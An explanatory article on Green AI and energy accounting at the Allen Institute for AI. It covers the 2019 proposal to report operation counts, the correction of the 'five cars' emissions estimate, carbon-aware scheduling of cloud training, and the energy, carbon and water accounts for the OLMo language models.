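# Green AI and energy accounting at the Allen Institute for AI

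## 2019: the proposal to report the computation behind a result

Green AI is artificial intelligence research that gets new results without increasing the amount of computation, and ideally while reducing it. The term comes from the position paper *Green AI* (2019), in which Schwartz, Dodge and two colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, asked researchers in their field to report the amount of computation behind a result as well as its accuracy. Energy accounting is the related practice of working out how much electricity that computation uses, and the greenhouse gas emissions and water use associated with that electricity. Ai2 has since produced such accounts for training in the cloud and for its own language models.

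Roy Schwartz and Jesse Dodge contributed equally to the 2019 paper. Their co-authors were Noah Smith, who also worked at the University of Washington, and Oren Etzioni, then Ai2's chief executive. The four contrasted Green AI with what they called Red AI, research that gains accuracy through massive computation. They thought Red AI was valuable but "overly dominant", and objected as much to its price, which kept out students and poorer institutions, as to its emissions.

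### From chip to carbon

Neural networks are programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Inference is using the trained network to produce an output. Settings called hyperparameters, such as the number of layers or the size of each adjustment, have to be fixed before training begins. Nobody can calculate the best values in advance, so a project usually trains many versions of a network and keeps one.

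Most of the arithmetic runs on graphics processors (GPUs) or on purpose-built chips such as Google's TPUs. Getting from the chips to their emissions is a matter of multiplication:

kg of CO2 equivalent = hours × number of chips × average power per chip (in kW) × PUE × carbon intensity

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1.5 means that cooling and electrical losses add 50% to the equipment's energy use. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. It varies more than any other term in the formula that a researcher cannot observe directly. *Toward Sustainable HPC* (2023) gives figures of under 50 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour for wind and solar power and more than 800 for coal.

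### The setting: 300,000-fold growth and "five cars"

The Ai2 proposal drew on two estimates. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months; doubling every two years would have given a factor of 7. The estimate runs from AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a system that plays Go. The worked calculations, in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, are meant to be accurate only within a factor of two or three. The choice of end point also makes a large difference, since a machine-translation system in the same calculations used about 14,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, a twentieth of the headline figure.

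The second estimate converted computation into carbon emissions. For *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, published in June 2019, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum ran several language models on their own GPUs for up to a day each and sampled the power draw. They took the full training times from the original papers, then applied a PUE of 1.58 and the American average of 0.954 pounds of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour. They estimated that training BERT, a language model from Google, on GPUs would emit 1,438 pounds (about 650 kg), somewhat less than one passenger's round-trip flight between New York and San Francisco. Their most widely quoted figure was 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), about what five cars emit in their lifetimes, fuel included. That estimate was for a neural architecture search, an automated search for a better network design, which Google researchers had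 run.

That figure was 88 times the corrected one. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, who included the researchers behind the search, explained that the search had tested its candidates on a small stand-in task, whereas Strubell and colleagues had assumed the full-size one. The smaller network reduced the computation per training step by a factor of 2.3, and smaller batches of examples reduced it by another factor of 8. Together these reduce the estimate from 284 tonnes to 15.2. The rest of the correction replaces an average American data centre and its GPUs with what Google actually used. The search ran on 200 TPUs for 6.8 days at 208 watts each (including memory, fans and host processors), in a data centre with a PUE of 1.10 and emissions of 0.431 kg of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour. The formula above then gives about 6,800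 kWh at the machines, 7,500 kWh with overheads, and 3.2 tonnes of CO2 equivalent.

Most of the people who corrected the estimate worked at Google and had an interest in a low number. But the larger reduction, to 15.2 tonnes, relies on details published in the paper on the search, though scattered over several subsections. Only the further reduction to 3.2 tonnes depends on Google's internal measurements.

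Newspapers took the "five cars" for the emissions from training any AI model. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, traces the spread of that misreading to a tweet that showed the figure in a table. The same 2019 study had put one ordinary training run at 26 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent. The 2025 paper adds that developers now report emissions above the old figure for recent language models, with 1,248 tonnes for Google's Gemma family and 11,390 tonnes for Meta's Llama 3. The five-car figure was therefore wrong for the search and misleading as an average, and it is low for a large language model now. Patterson and colleagues concluded that researchers should publish energy and emissions themselves, since outsiders who reconstruct them afterwards will get them wrong.

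### What makes a result expensive

Schwartz and colleagues reduce the cost of a result R to three factors:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

E is the cost of processing a single example, D the size of the training dataset, and H the number of hyperparameter experiments. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so doubling any one factor doubles the cost.

If a network needs 10 billion operations to process one training example, the dataset has a million examples, and the team tries 100 combinations of settings, the total is 10^10 × 10^6 × 10^2 = 10^18 operations. A paper that reports only the run the team kept will show 10^16, one per cent of the work. Doubling all three factors would multiply the total by eight. The equation leaves out the number of passes through the data (with ten passes the total would be 10^19), and it assumes that every experiment needs the same amount of computation. "Green AI"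 acknowledges both simplifications.

All three factors were growing. For E, "Green AI" cites models with 1.5 billion parameters, including Ai2's own Grover, compared with about 350 million in BERT's large version. For D, BERT was trained on 3 billion word fragments and its successor XLNet on 32 billion. For H, Google researchers trained more than 12,800 networks in one architecture search.

H is the hardest factor to see in a paper, and the best evidence on it came from Strubell and colleagues, who examined the logs of one of their own language projects. Over 172 days, the project ran 4,789 jobs and used 239,942 GPU-hours. Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours, so the whole project used about 2,000 times as much GPU time as a single run. The equation's second simplification, which treats every job as a full-length run, would put the ratio at 4,789, but some jobs crashed within minutes.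 This was one project by one university group, and the ratio may not hold for a laboratory that trains a single giant model and can run few trials at full size. Ai2 later measured what share of the computation for its own models went to trials.

Accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of each of the three factors, so each further gain of the same size multiplies the computation required. The paper compares two image-recognition networks, ResNet and its successor ResNeXt. ResNeXt used almost 35% more operations per image and gained 0.5 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection. This is a single pair of models, and the comparison counts only inference, so it covers E but not D or H. Whether the gain justifies the extra computation depends on what the network is for, and readers can judge that only if a paper reports both numbers.

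To show that AI research favored accuracy over efficiency, Schwartz and colleagues took 60 papers from three leading conferences and noted what each claimed as its main contribution. Accuracy was a main aim in 90% of the papers from ACL (language), 80% from NeurIPS (machine learning in general) and 75% from CVPR (computer vision). Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers claimed a new efficiency result. The share at NeurIPS was 55%, because many papers there prove how fast a method converges, which Schwartz and colleagues counted as an efficiency result.

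The survey of 60 papers is good enough to support the claim that most papers at these conferences aimed at accuracy, but not to rank the conferences or serve as a baseline for later change. The percentages are all multiples of five, which would fit twenty papers per conference. If so, the gap between ACL and CVPR is three papers, and the 95% confidence interval for CVPR's 75% runs from about 53% to 89%. The authors also sorted the papers themselves, with a thesis to support, and report no check by a second reader.

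### Choosing a unit

Papers need a unit to report "work". "Green AI" calls for one that stays the same across laboratories, years and machines, and considers five candidates.

The goal is to reduce carbon emissions, but these depend on the local grid, so the same run gives different figures in different places and at different hours. Electricity use doesn't depend on the grid, and many GPUs report their own consumption, but a newer chip uses less electricity for the same job, which makes an old method run on it look better than it is. Running time also depends on the chip, as well as on whatever else the machine is doing. The number of parameters doesn't depend on the machine, but networks use their parameters differently. AlexNet, for example, has more parameters than ResNet but needs far fewer operations.

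"Green AI" proposed reporting FPO, the number of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) needed to produce a result. Strubell and colleagues had asked for a hardware-independent measure of this kind a month earlier. The more common term is FLOPs, which the Ai2 authors avoided because it has no single definition.

Researchers can calculate the number of operations from the network's design without running it. The most common step is matrix multiplication. Multiplying a matrix of 100 rows and 200 columns by one of 200 rows and 50 columns gives a matrix with 100 × 50 = 5,000 entries. Each entry takes 200 multiplications and 199 additions, so the step takes 5,000 × 399 = 1,995,000 operations. In general, multiplying an n × m matrix by an m × p matrix takes np(2m − 1) operations, which people round to 2nmp. Adding up the operations in every step gives the number needed to process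 one example.

OpenAI estimated the operations needed to train a large version of ResNet from its 11.4 billion multiply-add pairs per image. It multiplied that number by 2 to count both the multiplication and the addition, and by 3 because training also sends corrections backwards through the network. Training made 128 passes through 1.2 million images, for a total of about 10^19 operations.

### The other proposals

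The proposal centred on the operation count but included several smaller requests. One was for authors to state a model's "price tag", the financial cost of developing, training and running it, so that others have a baseline to beat. The paper gives some examples, including Grover, which used 256 TPU chips for two weeks at an estimated cost of $25,000.

"Green AI" also proposes that researchers publish a curve of accuracy against budget. Dodge, Schwartz, Smith and two colleagues had just worked out how to compute such a curve, which shows the expected best result after a given number of trials. Suppose, for example, that method A scores 80% whatever the settings, while method B scores 90% with one setting in ten and 70% with the rest. After one random trial, B's expected score is 72%. After k trials, its expected best is 70 + 20 × (1 − 0.9^k), which passes 80 at the seventh trial. A team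 should therefore choose A if it can run only five trials and B if it can run fifty, but a table of best scores would show only that B scored higher.

"Green AI" also recommends that reviewers give credit for efficiency even when a paper sets no accuracy record, and that organisations continue to release trained models so that others need not train them again. It suggests that authors report results at several dataset sizes, so that newcomers can compare their work at the smallest. The paper presents Green AI as an option and says that Red AI has contributions to make too. Its standard for success is social as well as environmental, in that "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" should be able to write a paper fit for a leading conference. This helps explain why it proposes reporting operations rather than tonnes of carbon, since an operation count shows that undergraduate whether a method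 is within reach and a carbon figure does not.

### How well operations stand in for time and energy

The 2019 paper acknowledges two weaknesses of FPO as a measure. It leaves out memory use, which can add to both energy consumption and monetary cost. It also depends on how well the program is written, since two implementations of the same model may perform very different amounts of computation.

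The revised version, *Green AI* (2020), published in *Communications of the ACM*, softens several claims. FPO, described in 2019 as "strongly correlated" with running time, is now "often" correlated with it. A new caveat, placed first as the most important, is that moving data between components takes energy that counting additions and multiplications does not capture. The definition of Green AI no longer requires research to hold computational cost level, only to take it into account and encourage a reduction. Measuring carbon is now "difficult" rather than "impractical". The revised version keeps the cost equation, the survey and the recommendation of FPO.

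*Towards Green Automated Machine Learning* (2021) goes further and calls FPO a hardware-dependent measure, although the main reason for choosing FPO was that it did not depend on hardware. The two positions can be reconciled. The count on paper is the same for every chip, but the software that drives a chip can choose among several algorithms for the same step, and those algorithms may perform different operations.

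Figures from Google show that a workload's share of operations can differ greatly from its share of energy use. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, sampled one week in April of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Machine learning accounted for 70 to 80% of the company's floating-point operations and 10 to 15% of its energy. The comparison is loose because much of Google's other computing presumably involves little floating-point arithmetic, but no one could have calculated the energy share from the share of operations.

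The most detailed test is *FLOPs vs Real Work* (Barba Roque and Cruz, 2026), which repeated a 2022 study of convolutional layers, the building blocks of many image-recognition networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights (the kernel) across an image. The number of floating-point operations it performs is 2 × kernel area × image area × input channels × output channels, where channels are the parallel sheets of numbers that make up the image. Enlarging one factor and shrinking another can therefore leave the count unchanged. The original study used a laptop GPU with 1,024 cores. The replication used an Nvidia RTX 4090 with 16,384 cores and averaged 2,000 runs of every configuration in seven experiments.

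Three of the experiments held the operation count constant, but the running times still differed. When the kernel grew and the image shrank to compensate, time rose roughly with the square of the kernel's width, because a GPU can spread work across an image more easily than across a kernel. With 150 channels, a layer's time fell from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds once the kernel passed a width of 19. Beyond that width, the layer ran faster than one with 100 channels, which has less than half as many operations. In another experiment, layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of four ran 17 to 20% faster than the rest, so adding a channel could shorten the run even though it raised the operation count.

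The 2022 study also offered a corrected count that allows for image and kernel size. On the new GPU, the correction worked in one experiment, with typical errors of 2 to 13% of the measured range, but in the others it was mostly too low, by as much as 82%. This evidence is weaker because Barba Roque and Cruz had to guess at several steps. The 2022 study was published without the code for timing the layers or fitting the formula, and it did not name its software library. Its formula also counts two operations per multiply-add, while its published code counts one. Barba Roque and Cruz say a wrong guess could account for part of the failure.

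The replication is limited evidence against the 2019 proposal because it timed single layers during inference on one GPU and did not measure energy or training. A 2020 study by Peter Henderson and colleagues, which Barba Roque and Cruz also review, provides better evidence on energy. It found little correlation between operations and energy across different designs of image classifier, but a significant correlation among models of the same design. This suggests that FPO is sound for comparing a large ResNet with a small one, but unreliable for comparing one group's new design with another's, which is the comparison Schwartz and colleagues most wanted.

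A count of computation can still separate better algorithms from better chips, which a meter cannot do. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* tracked how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. It found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat an earlier translation system with 61 times less training computation three years later. Measuring hours or kilowatt-hours would have mixed that gain with three years of improvements in chips. Emissions depend on those chips and on the electricity supply, so in 2022 Ai2 researchers accounted for them using measured power and the location and time of each run.

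## 2022: measuring the carbon of cloud training by place and hour

The 2019 paper did not use carbon as its measure because emissions depend on the local grid. *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (Dodge, Prewitt et al., 2022) studied that dependence. It asked what cloud providers should tell customers about the emissions from their jobs, and whether customers can lower those emissions by moving a job to another place or hour. Its ten authors included three of the four from the 2019 paper (Dodge, Schwartz and Smith), along with Emma Strubell and researchers from several universities, Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and Microsoft, whose Azure cloud they studied. They proposed that providers show each customer the emissions of their rented machine while it is running.

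### What the score counts

The paper's formula comes from the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*:

SCI = ((E × I) + M) per R

E is the electricity the software uses, in kilowatt-hours, and I is the carbon intensity of the grid that supplies it. M is the software's share of the embodied emissions, which come from making and disposing of the hardware. R is the unit of work scored, here one training job. The foundation illustrates M with a device that has 1,000 kg of embodied emissions and a four-year working life. If a customer reserves the whole device for an hour, their share is about 28 grams.

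Dodge and colleagues measured only E × I, the operational emissions, and counted only the electricity used by GPUs. Cloud customers often share processors, memory and storage, so it is hard to divide that electricity among them, but a GPU usually serves one customer at a time. To check how much this leaves out, they trained BERT for 12 hours on one GPU in an ordinary server and sampled the power draw of each component. The GPU averaged 187.1 watts out of 251.6, or 74%. That figure is best read as about three quarters, because this was a single test and the readings for the two banks of memory (23.0 and 9.3 watts) almost exactly repeat those for the two processors (22.9 and 9.3), which may be a coincidence or an error.

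The paper's totals are therefore underestimates, as its authors point out. Counting the server's other components would raise the electricity total by about a third, and multiplying the result by 1.59, the global average PUE they cite, would bring it to slightly more than double the GPU figure. The gap should be smaller in a server with several GPUs or an efficient data centre. The foundation now asks users to count data-centre overheads and the electricity drawn by hardware they have reserved but are not using.

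### Average and marginal emissions

The term I can be either average or marginal carbon intensity. Average carbon intensity is a grid's total emissions divided by its total generation. Marginal carbon intensity is the emissions caused by one more kilowatt-hour of demand, and depends on which power plant meets that demand.

Suppose a region uses 1,000 MWh in an hour. Wind farms supply 800 MWh with no emissions, and a gas plant supplies 200 MWh at 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the average intensity is 100 grams per kilowatt-hour. The wind farms are already producing all they can, so if a training job draws one more megawatt-hour, the gas plant has to burn more fuel. The job adds 500 kg of emissions, but multiplying its energy use by the average intensity gives only 100 kg.

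In a second region, coal plants that are slow to turn down supply 500 MWh at 800 grams per kilowatt-hour. Wind farms supply the other 500 and have switched off some turbines for lack of demand. The average intensity is 400 grams, but the marginal intensity is zero, because a wind farm can meet the extra demand by restarting a turbine. A customer who compared averages would choose the first region and cause 500 kg of emissions that choosing the second would have avoided.

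Dodge and colleagues preferred marginal rates for this reason. They wanted to tell customers how much a decision would change emissions, which is called consequential accounting. Attributional accounting instead divides past emissions among users, and average rates work better for that. Applying the marginal rate to every user in the first region would give a total of 500 tonnes, when the gas plant emitted only 100.

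Carbon offsets and certificates or contracts for renewable power cannot lower an SCI score. Dodge and colleagues write that "purchasing clean energy is not the same as consuming clean energy." After these purchases, the job still draws the same electricity from the same grid.

This puts the method in conflict with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, one of the most widely used standards for corporate emissions. Its Scope 2 rules for purchased electricity require one figure based on the grid's average carbon intensity and, where contracts for electricity exist, another based on those contracts. Dodge and colleagues acknowledged the conflict and argued for revisiting the rules.

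A revision began that same year, but it has not adopted marginal rates. According to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), the proposal keeps both figures and still uses attributional accounting, though companies would have to use the most precise grid factors that are freely available. Respondents disagreed about whether moving electricity use to cleaner hours actually reduces emissions.

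A separate consultation, summarised in the GHG Protocol's *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026), included a question about a formula that uses marginal rates to estimate the effect of electricity projects. Of the 133 respondents to the question, 84 (63%) thought the formula inappropriate. Many objected to the hourly data it would need, and others complained that it counted the emissions a project avoids but ignored those that consumption causes, so the result was not simply a vote against marginal accounting.

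Version 1.0 of the Green Software Foundation's specification, now an ISO standard, defined I as marginal intensity. Version 1.1 also allows average intensity, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of sci*. In the first region above, two teams following the current rules could therefore publish operational scores a factor of five apart for the same job.

The main weakness of marginal rates is that nobody can observe them. *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (Wiesner and Kao, 2025) explains that prices, transmission limits and the decisions of many separate operators determine which plant responds to extra demand. Data providers have to estimate that response with models of how the grid behaved in the past, and different models can give very different answers. WattTime, which supplied the data for the 2022 paper, concedes that it has no ground truth to test its estimates against.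 Another provider, Electricity Maps, has dropped its marginal data. Wiesner and Kao would prefer a published measure of the surplus power on a grid, because a marginal rate doesn't show how much extra demand that surplus could meet before another plant has to start.

Researchers who schedule computing jobs remain divided over whether to use average or marginal carbon intensity. *Let's Wait Awhile* (2021) used averages because the marginal data were too uncertain. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) used both. It compared two January days a week apart and found that average intensity followed a similar pattern on both days, while marginal intensity varied significantly. *CATS* (2026), a simulator for scheduling jobs in AI data centres, uses marginal rates throughout. Ai2's later accounts of its OLMo models use average grid factors,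 which seems right for a published total that other people need to be able to check. The marginal rate is the relevant quantity for deciding when to run a job, but its error is unknown, and that error affects every saving that Dodge and colleagues calculated.

### Eleven models in sixteen regions

Dodge and colleagues recorded the electricity used to train 11 models. Two were versions of BERT, one trained from scratch and one fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular task. Eight were image-recognition networks, and the last was a language model with 6.1 billion parameters. The smallest job took about 20 minutes on one GPU, and the largest ran for eight days on 256 GPUs.

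They then obtained WattTime's marginal emissions rates for 16 Azure regions in 2020, at five-minute intervals. For each region, they multiplied the electricity a job used in each interval by the corresponding rate, then added the results to calculate the emissions the job would have caused there. They measured the electricity use but calculated the regional emissions without running each job in all 16 regions.

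Training a small version of BERT took 36 hours on eight GPUs and used 37.3 kWh. It would have emitted about 7 kg of CO2 in the cleanest region and 26 kg in the dirtiest. Each region's figure stayed fairly steady through the year, so the region mattered much more than the month.

Training the large language model used 13.8 MWh in eight days, but the team stopped it after about 13% of the full run. A full run would have taken 60 days and used an estimated 103.5 MWh, emitting between 21 and 78 tonnes of CO2 depending on the region. These figures agree with the paper's averages for its cleanest and dirtiest regions, 200 and 755 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. For both BERT and the large model, moving from the dirtiest region to the cleanest would cut emissions by about 73%. Moving from a middling region would save less, and computing in the cleaner region may cost more or require an expensive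 data transfer.

### Choosing the hour

The time of day matters less. On three days in the Central US region, starting the six-hour BERT fine-tuning job at midnight instead of 6 a.m. would have raised its emissions by 6 to 8%. Dodge and colleagues tested two ways of exploiting such differences.

Flexible Start checks every start time in the next N hours, in five-minute steps, and picks the one with the lowest total emissions. The job then runs without a break. Pause and Resume has a window of N hours plus the job's length. It runs the job in as many of the cleanest five-minute intervals in that window as the job needs, and pauses it in between.

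For example, a two-hour job might use 1 kWh per hour on a grid whose carbon intensity over the next four hours will be 300, 500, 200 and 600 grams per kWh. Starting the job immediately would emit 800 grams. If the job can be delayed by up to two hours, in whole-hour steps, Flexible Start would start it an hour later and reduce emissions to 700 grams. Pause and Resume would run it in the first and third hours, reducing emissions to 500 grams.

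The table shows the average savings across the 16 regions for four of the jobs. N is either 24 hours or the length of the job, and the second setting doubles the total time.

| Job | Running time | Flexible Start, 24 extra hours | Pause and Resume, 24 extra hours | Flexible Start, double time | Pause and Resume, double time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet 201 (images) | about 25 minutes | 25.9% | 27.1% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
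| BERT fine-tuning | 6 hours | 14.5% | 19.0% | 7.0% | 9.5% |
| BERT training | 36 hours | 3.4% | 8.5% | 4.1% | 11.0% |
| 6.1-billion-parameter model | 8 days | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 11.4% |

A short job can fit inside the cleanest part of the day, so Flexible Start gets nearly all of the available saving and pausing adds little. An eight-day job runs through eight days and nights whenever it starts, so delaying it by a few hours hardly changes its average carbon intensity. To lower that average, the job has to pause during high-carbon hours, and avoiding many of them requires a lot of extra time. Doubling the time allowed adds eight days for the large model but only 25 minutes for DenseNet, too short a period for the grid's carbon intensity to change much.

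Similar percentage savings can represent very different amounts of carbon, and the percentages also vary by region. DenseNet used 0.04 kWh, so cutting its emissions by a quarter saves only a few grams. In the West US region, where carbon intensity varies widely within a day, Flexible Start cut emissions by up to 80% for DenseNet, and pausing cut them by up to about 25% for the large model.

These savings are also upper bounds for long jobs, because both methods chose their hours using grid data for the whole period. WattTime's forecasts extended only 24 hours ahead, which is enough for DenseNet but not for a run of eight or sixteen days. The simulation also left out any overhead from pausing. At the reported 0.27 pauses an hour, the large model would stop at least 50 times, and each time 256 GPUs would have to save their work and later reload it.

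The simulation also assigned no electricity to paused machines, which could matter more than the forecasts. The large model's GPUs drew about 280 watts each while working. If the customer kept them reserved during the pauses, an idle draw of just under 30 watts each would cancel the 11.4% saving, because the idling would fall in the hours with dirtier electricity. Doubling the reservation time would also double the job's share of embodied emissions. A customer who can release the machines during each pause avoids both the idle draw and the extra embodied emissions.

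The study also covered only nine regions in North America, six in Europe and one in Australia, because Dodge and colleagues could not get carbon data for other continents.

### Moving a job while it runs

Dodge and colleagues compared regions, but never moved a job once it had started. Vergallo, Cruz and colleagues simulated moving running jobs between regions in *On the Effectiveness of the 'Follow-the-Sun' Strategy in Mitigating the Carbon Footprint* (2025). They measured the electricity used by four fraud-detection programs, trained on 4.5 million transactions from an Italian bank. The jobs took between 2.5 and 16 hours on a machine with one GPU and used between 0.5 and 3.3 kWh. Vergallo and colleagues then combined these measurements with WattTime's marginal rates for seven European cities in 2021.

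In the static-start version of follow-the-sun, the job begins at once and the scheduler checks at fixed intervals, from 15 minutes to two hours, whether another city has become cleaner. If so, the job moves there. The flexible-start version also looks for the best starting time. With an allowance of 24 hours for every method that can wait, the average results were:

| Method | Emissions saved | Average delay |
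|---|---|---|
| Flexible Start | 5.7% | 7 h 54 min |
| Pause and Resume | 6.5% | 11 h 15 min |
| Follow-the-sun, static start | 5.9% | none |
| Follow-the-sun, flexible start | 14.6% | 15 h 36 min |

The static-start result is more useful for a team in a hurry, since it matches Flexible Start without the wait. Saving 14.6% requires the full 24-hour allowance. With six hours, the same four jobs save about 8% on average.

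It is less clear that following the sun produced the saving. Vergallo and colleagues compared their method with Flexible Start and Pause and Resume averaged over all seven cities, not with a job that stays in the cleanest city. Staying in one city would be much easier to arrange, and choosing the cleanest one might account for a good part of the gain.

Like the 2022 study, the simulation assumes perfect foresight and no overhead for pausing. It also assumes that every city has a machine available. Data transfer added almost no emissions because the dataset compressed to 0.32 gigabytes. Vergallo and colleagues warn that moving jobs could stop being worthwhile with larger datasets, that European privacy law restricts where personal data can go, and that jobs could queue up in the cleanest places if many customers adopted the method. They did not test any job longer than 16 hours, so the results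 provide little evidence about language models that train for weeks.

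## 2024 to 2026: energy, carbon and water in the OLMo accounts

In 2024 Ai2 began publishing energy figures for OLMo, its family of language models released with their training data and code. Later accounts added water, hardware manufacturing, failed and exploratory runs, and the training stages after pretraining. All of the accounts use a grid's average carbon intensity, not the hourly marginal rates used in 2022.

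### The same model on two grids

Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo twice, to check that their code worked equally well on AMD and Nvidia chips. The AMD run was on LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer powered by hydroelectricity, and the Nvidia run was in Australia. For each run, they sampled the power draw of one node (a server with several GPUs) every 25 milliseconds, averaged it over the run and multiplied the average by the number of nodes.

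The GPUs used 135 MWh on LUMI and 104 MWh in Australia, which makes the published total of 239 MWh. The LUMI model also trained on more text, 2.46 trillion tokens (word fragments) against 2 trillion, so the energy per trillion tokens was nearly the same, about 55 and 52 MWh. The emissions were not. With an assumed PUE of 1.1 and Australia's average carbon intensity of 0.610 kg per kilowatt-hour, the Australian run comes to:

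104 MWh × 1.1 × 0.610 = 70 tonnes of CO2 equivalent

For LUMI the same formula gives zero, because Groeneveld and colleagues followed the supercomputer's official data, which treat its electricity as carbon-neutral. Using an estimate they cite for hydropower, 0.024 kg per kilowatt-hour, the total would be 3.54 tonnes, still a twentieth of the Australian figure. The country therefore affects the result much more than the choice of factor does here.

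The 239 MWh figure excludes data-centre overhead, which would bring it to 263 MWh. It also excludes debugging, hyperparameter searches and downtime, so the report calls its estimates lower bounds.

### Water

Ai2's account of OLMo 2, the next generation, added water. The fullest explanation is in Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, which covers both generations:

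litres of water = GPU energy (in kWh) × PUE × (on-site WUE + off-site WUE)

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the water consumed per kilowatt-hour. It has an on-site term for cooling at the data centre and an off-site term for water that evaporates at power plants and so doesn't return to the local supply. Morrison and colleagues set the on-site term to zero because the cooling water circulates in a closed loop. For the off-site term, they used 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour for Ai2's cluster in Texas and 3.10 for the one in Iowa.

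Training the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, mostly in Texas, used 157 MWh including overheads, which works out to about 202,000 litres of water. Training the 13-billion-parameter version, mostly in Iowa, used 892,000 litres, over four times as much water for less than twice the energy. Comparing the two sites by carbon would have shown almost no difference, since the Iowa grid's carbon intensity is only 6% higher.

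The paper reports zero water use for the LUMI run. That can't be right on the paper's own account, because LUMI uses hydroelectric power and the paper lists hydroelectric plants among those that lose water to evaporation.

### Development runs and hardware

The 2019 cost equation included a factor H for the number of experiments. Morrison and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to publish the environmental impact of such experiments for a large language model. Before the final training runs, Ai2 made 813 development runs to choose settings, test data mixtures and fix instabilities. These used 680,000 GPU-hours and 459 MWh, and emitted 159 tonnes, compared with 312 tonnes for the final runs. About 70% of the development emissions came from work on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

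An Nvidia H100 GPU can draw up to 700 watts. The power logs show that the GPUs averaged just over 600 watts each while training OLMo 2, but their draw fell to about 100 watts whenever the software paused to save a copy of the model. The energy figures in the reports on Meta's Llama models are based on maximum power throughout, which would overstate the GPUs' energy use by about a sixth if Meta's chips behaved the same way.

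Manufacturing added 22 tonnes, the least certain figure in the account. Nvidia had not released manufacturing emissions for its GPUs, so the paper used an estimate of 3,700 kg of CO2 equivalent per eight-GPU server from a study of BLOOM, an earlier language model. That is 463 kg per GPU, or 0.013 kg for each hour of a four-year life, and the project used 1.65 million GPU-hours. The calculation assumes that the GPUs are always in use. If they were in use only half the time, the manufacturing emissions for each hour of use would double.

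The estimate of water used in manufacturing starts from about 100 litres per chip, based on reported water use at the chipmaker TSMC, and adds two litres for mining rare earths. The total for the whole project is 4,800 litres, which looks negligible beside the 2.76 million litres that evaporated at power plants, but the estimate excludes every part of the server except the chip.

Altogether the paper reports 493 tonnes and 2,769 kilolitres (kL), or thousand litres.

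### When use overtakes training

Ai2 didn't run these models as a public service, so Morrison and colleagues simulated one. They sent 2,400 prompts from real chatbot conversations to a model on a single H100 and measured the energy. The break-even point is the number of requests at which emissions from use equal those from training:

break-even = emissions from the final training run ÷ emissions per request

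Training the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 emitted 52 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. In a test of 2,400 requests, answering them emitted 6 grams when they all arrived at once, or 2.5 milligrams each. At that rate, the model would have to answer about 21 billion requests to emit as much as its training did. When the requests arrived at one per second, answering them emitted 119 grams, which lowered that number to about 1 billion. Emissions differed because a GPU can answer many requests together in a batch. It ran for about 90 seconds when the requests arrived together and for 40 minutes when they arrived one per second.

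A service with 100 million requests a day would therefore pass the break-even point after between eleven days and seven months. The carbon figures for training include the PUE but those for use do not, and correcting this would lower the break-even points by a sixth. However, the training figure covers only the final run, and adding a share of the development runs would raise the break-even points by about half.

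### Olmo 3: the whole pipeline

By the time of Olmo 3, training had many more stages. Pretraining on trillions of tokens still came first, followed by "mid-training" on a smaller, carefully chosen dataset and then training on long documents. Post-training started with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated example answers. This was followed by preference optimisation, which used pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning. The family has models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each size comes in an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first.

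In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) accounted for all of these stages. They put the total at about 12.3 GWh, 4,251 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and 15,887 kL of water. They added one factor to the earlier formula, multiplying GPU energy by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment before applying the PUE.

The largest single run, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model, shows how it works. It took 1,050,287 GPU-hours at an average of about 649 watts:

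1,050,287 hours × 0.649 kW × 1.74 × 1.2 = about 1,423,000 kWh

At the Texas utility's 0.332 kg per kilowatt-hour, that is 472 tonnes. At 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour, it is 1,835 kL of water.

Final runs of every kind, for both model sizes, emitted 647 tonnes, while development emitted 2,757 tonnes. Development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours, not counting 4.9 million hours on other hardware to generate training data. Its share was lowest in pretraining, at 68.5%, because the final pretraining runs are so large. It was 97.5% in mid-training and over 91% in every stage of post-training.

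Ai2 has since used the figure to argue for openness. In *Open by design* (2026), it says that when a laboratory publishes its exploratory work, others can avoid repeating it. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured how many runs publishing OLMo has saved. The same announcement introduces a new cluster of Nvidia B300 systems but gives no figures for its power or energy use.

### Why reasoning models cost more to post-train

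Post-training the 32-billion-parameter Think model used 98,464 kWh, about 17 times the 5,659 kWh used for its Instruct counterpart. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

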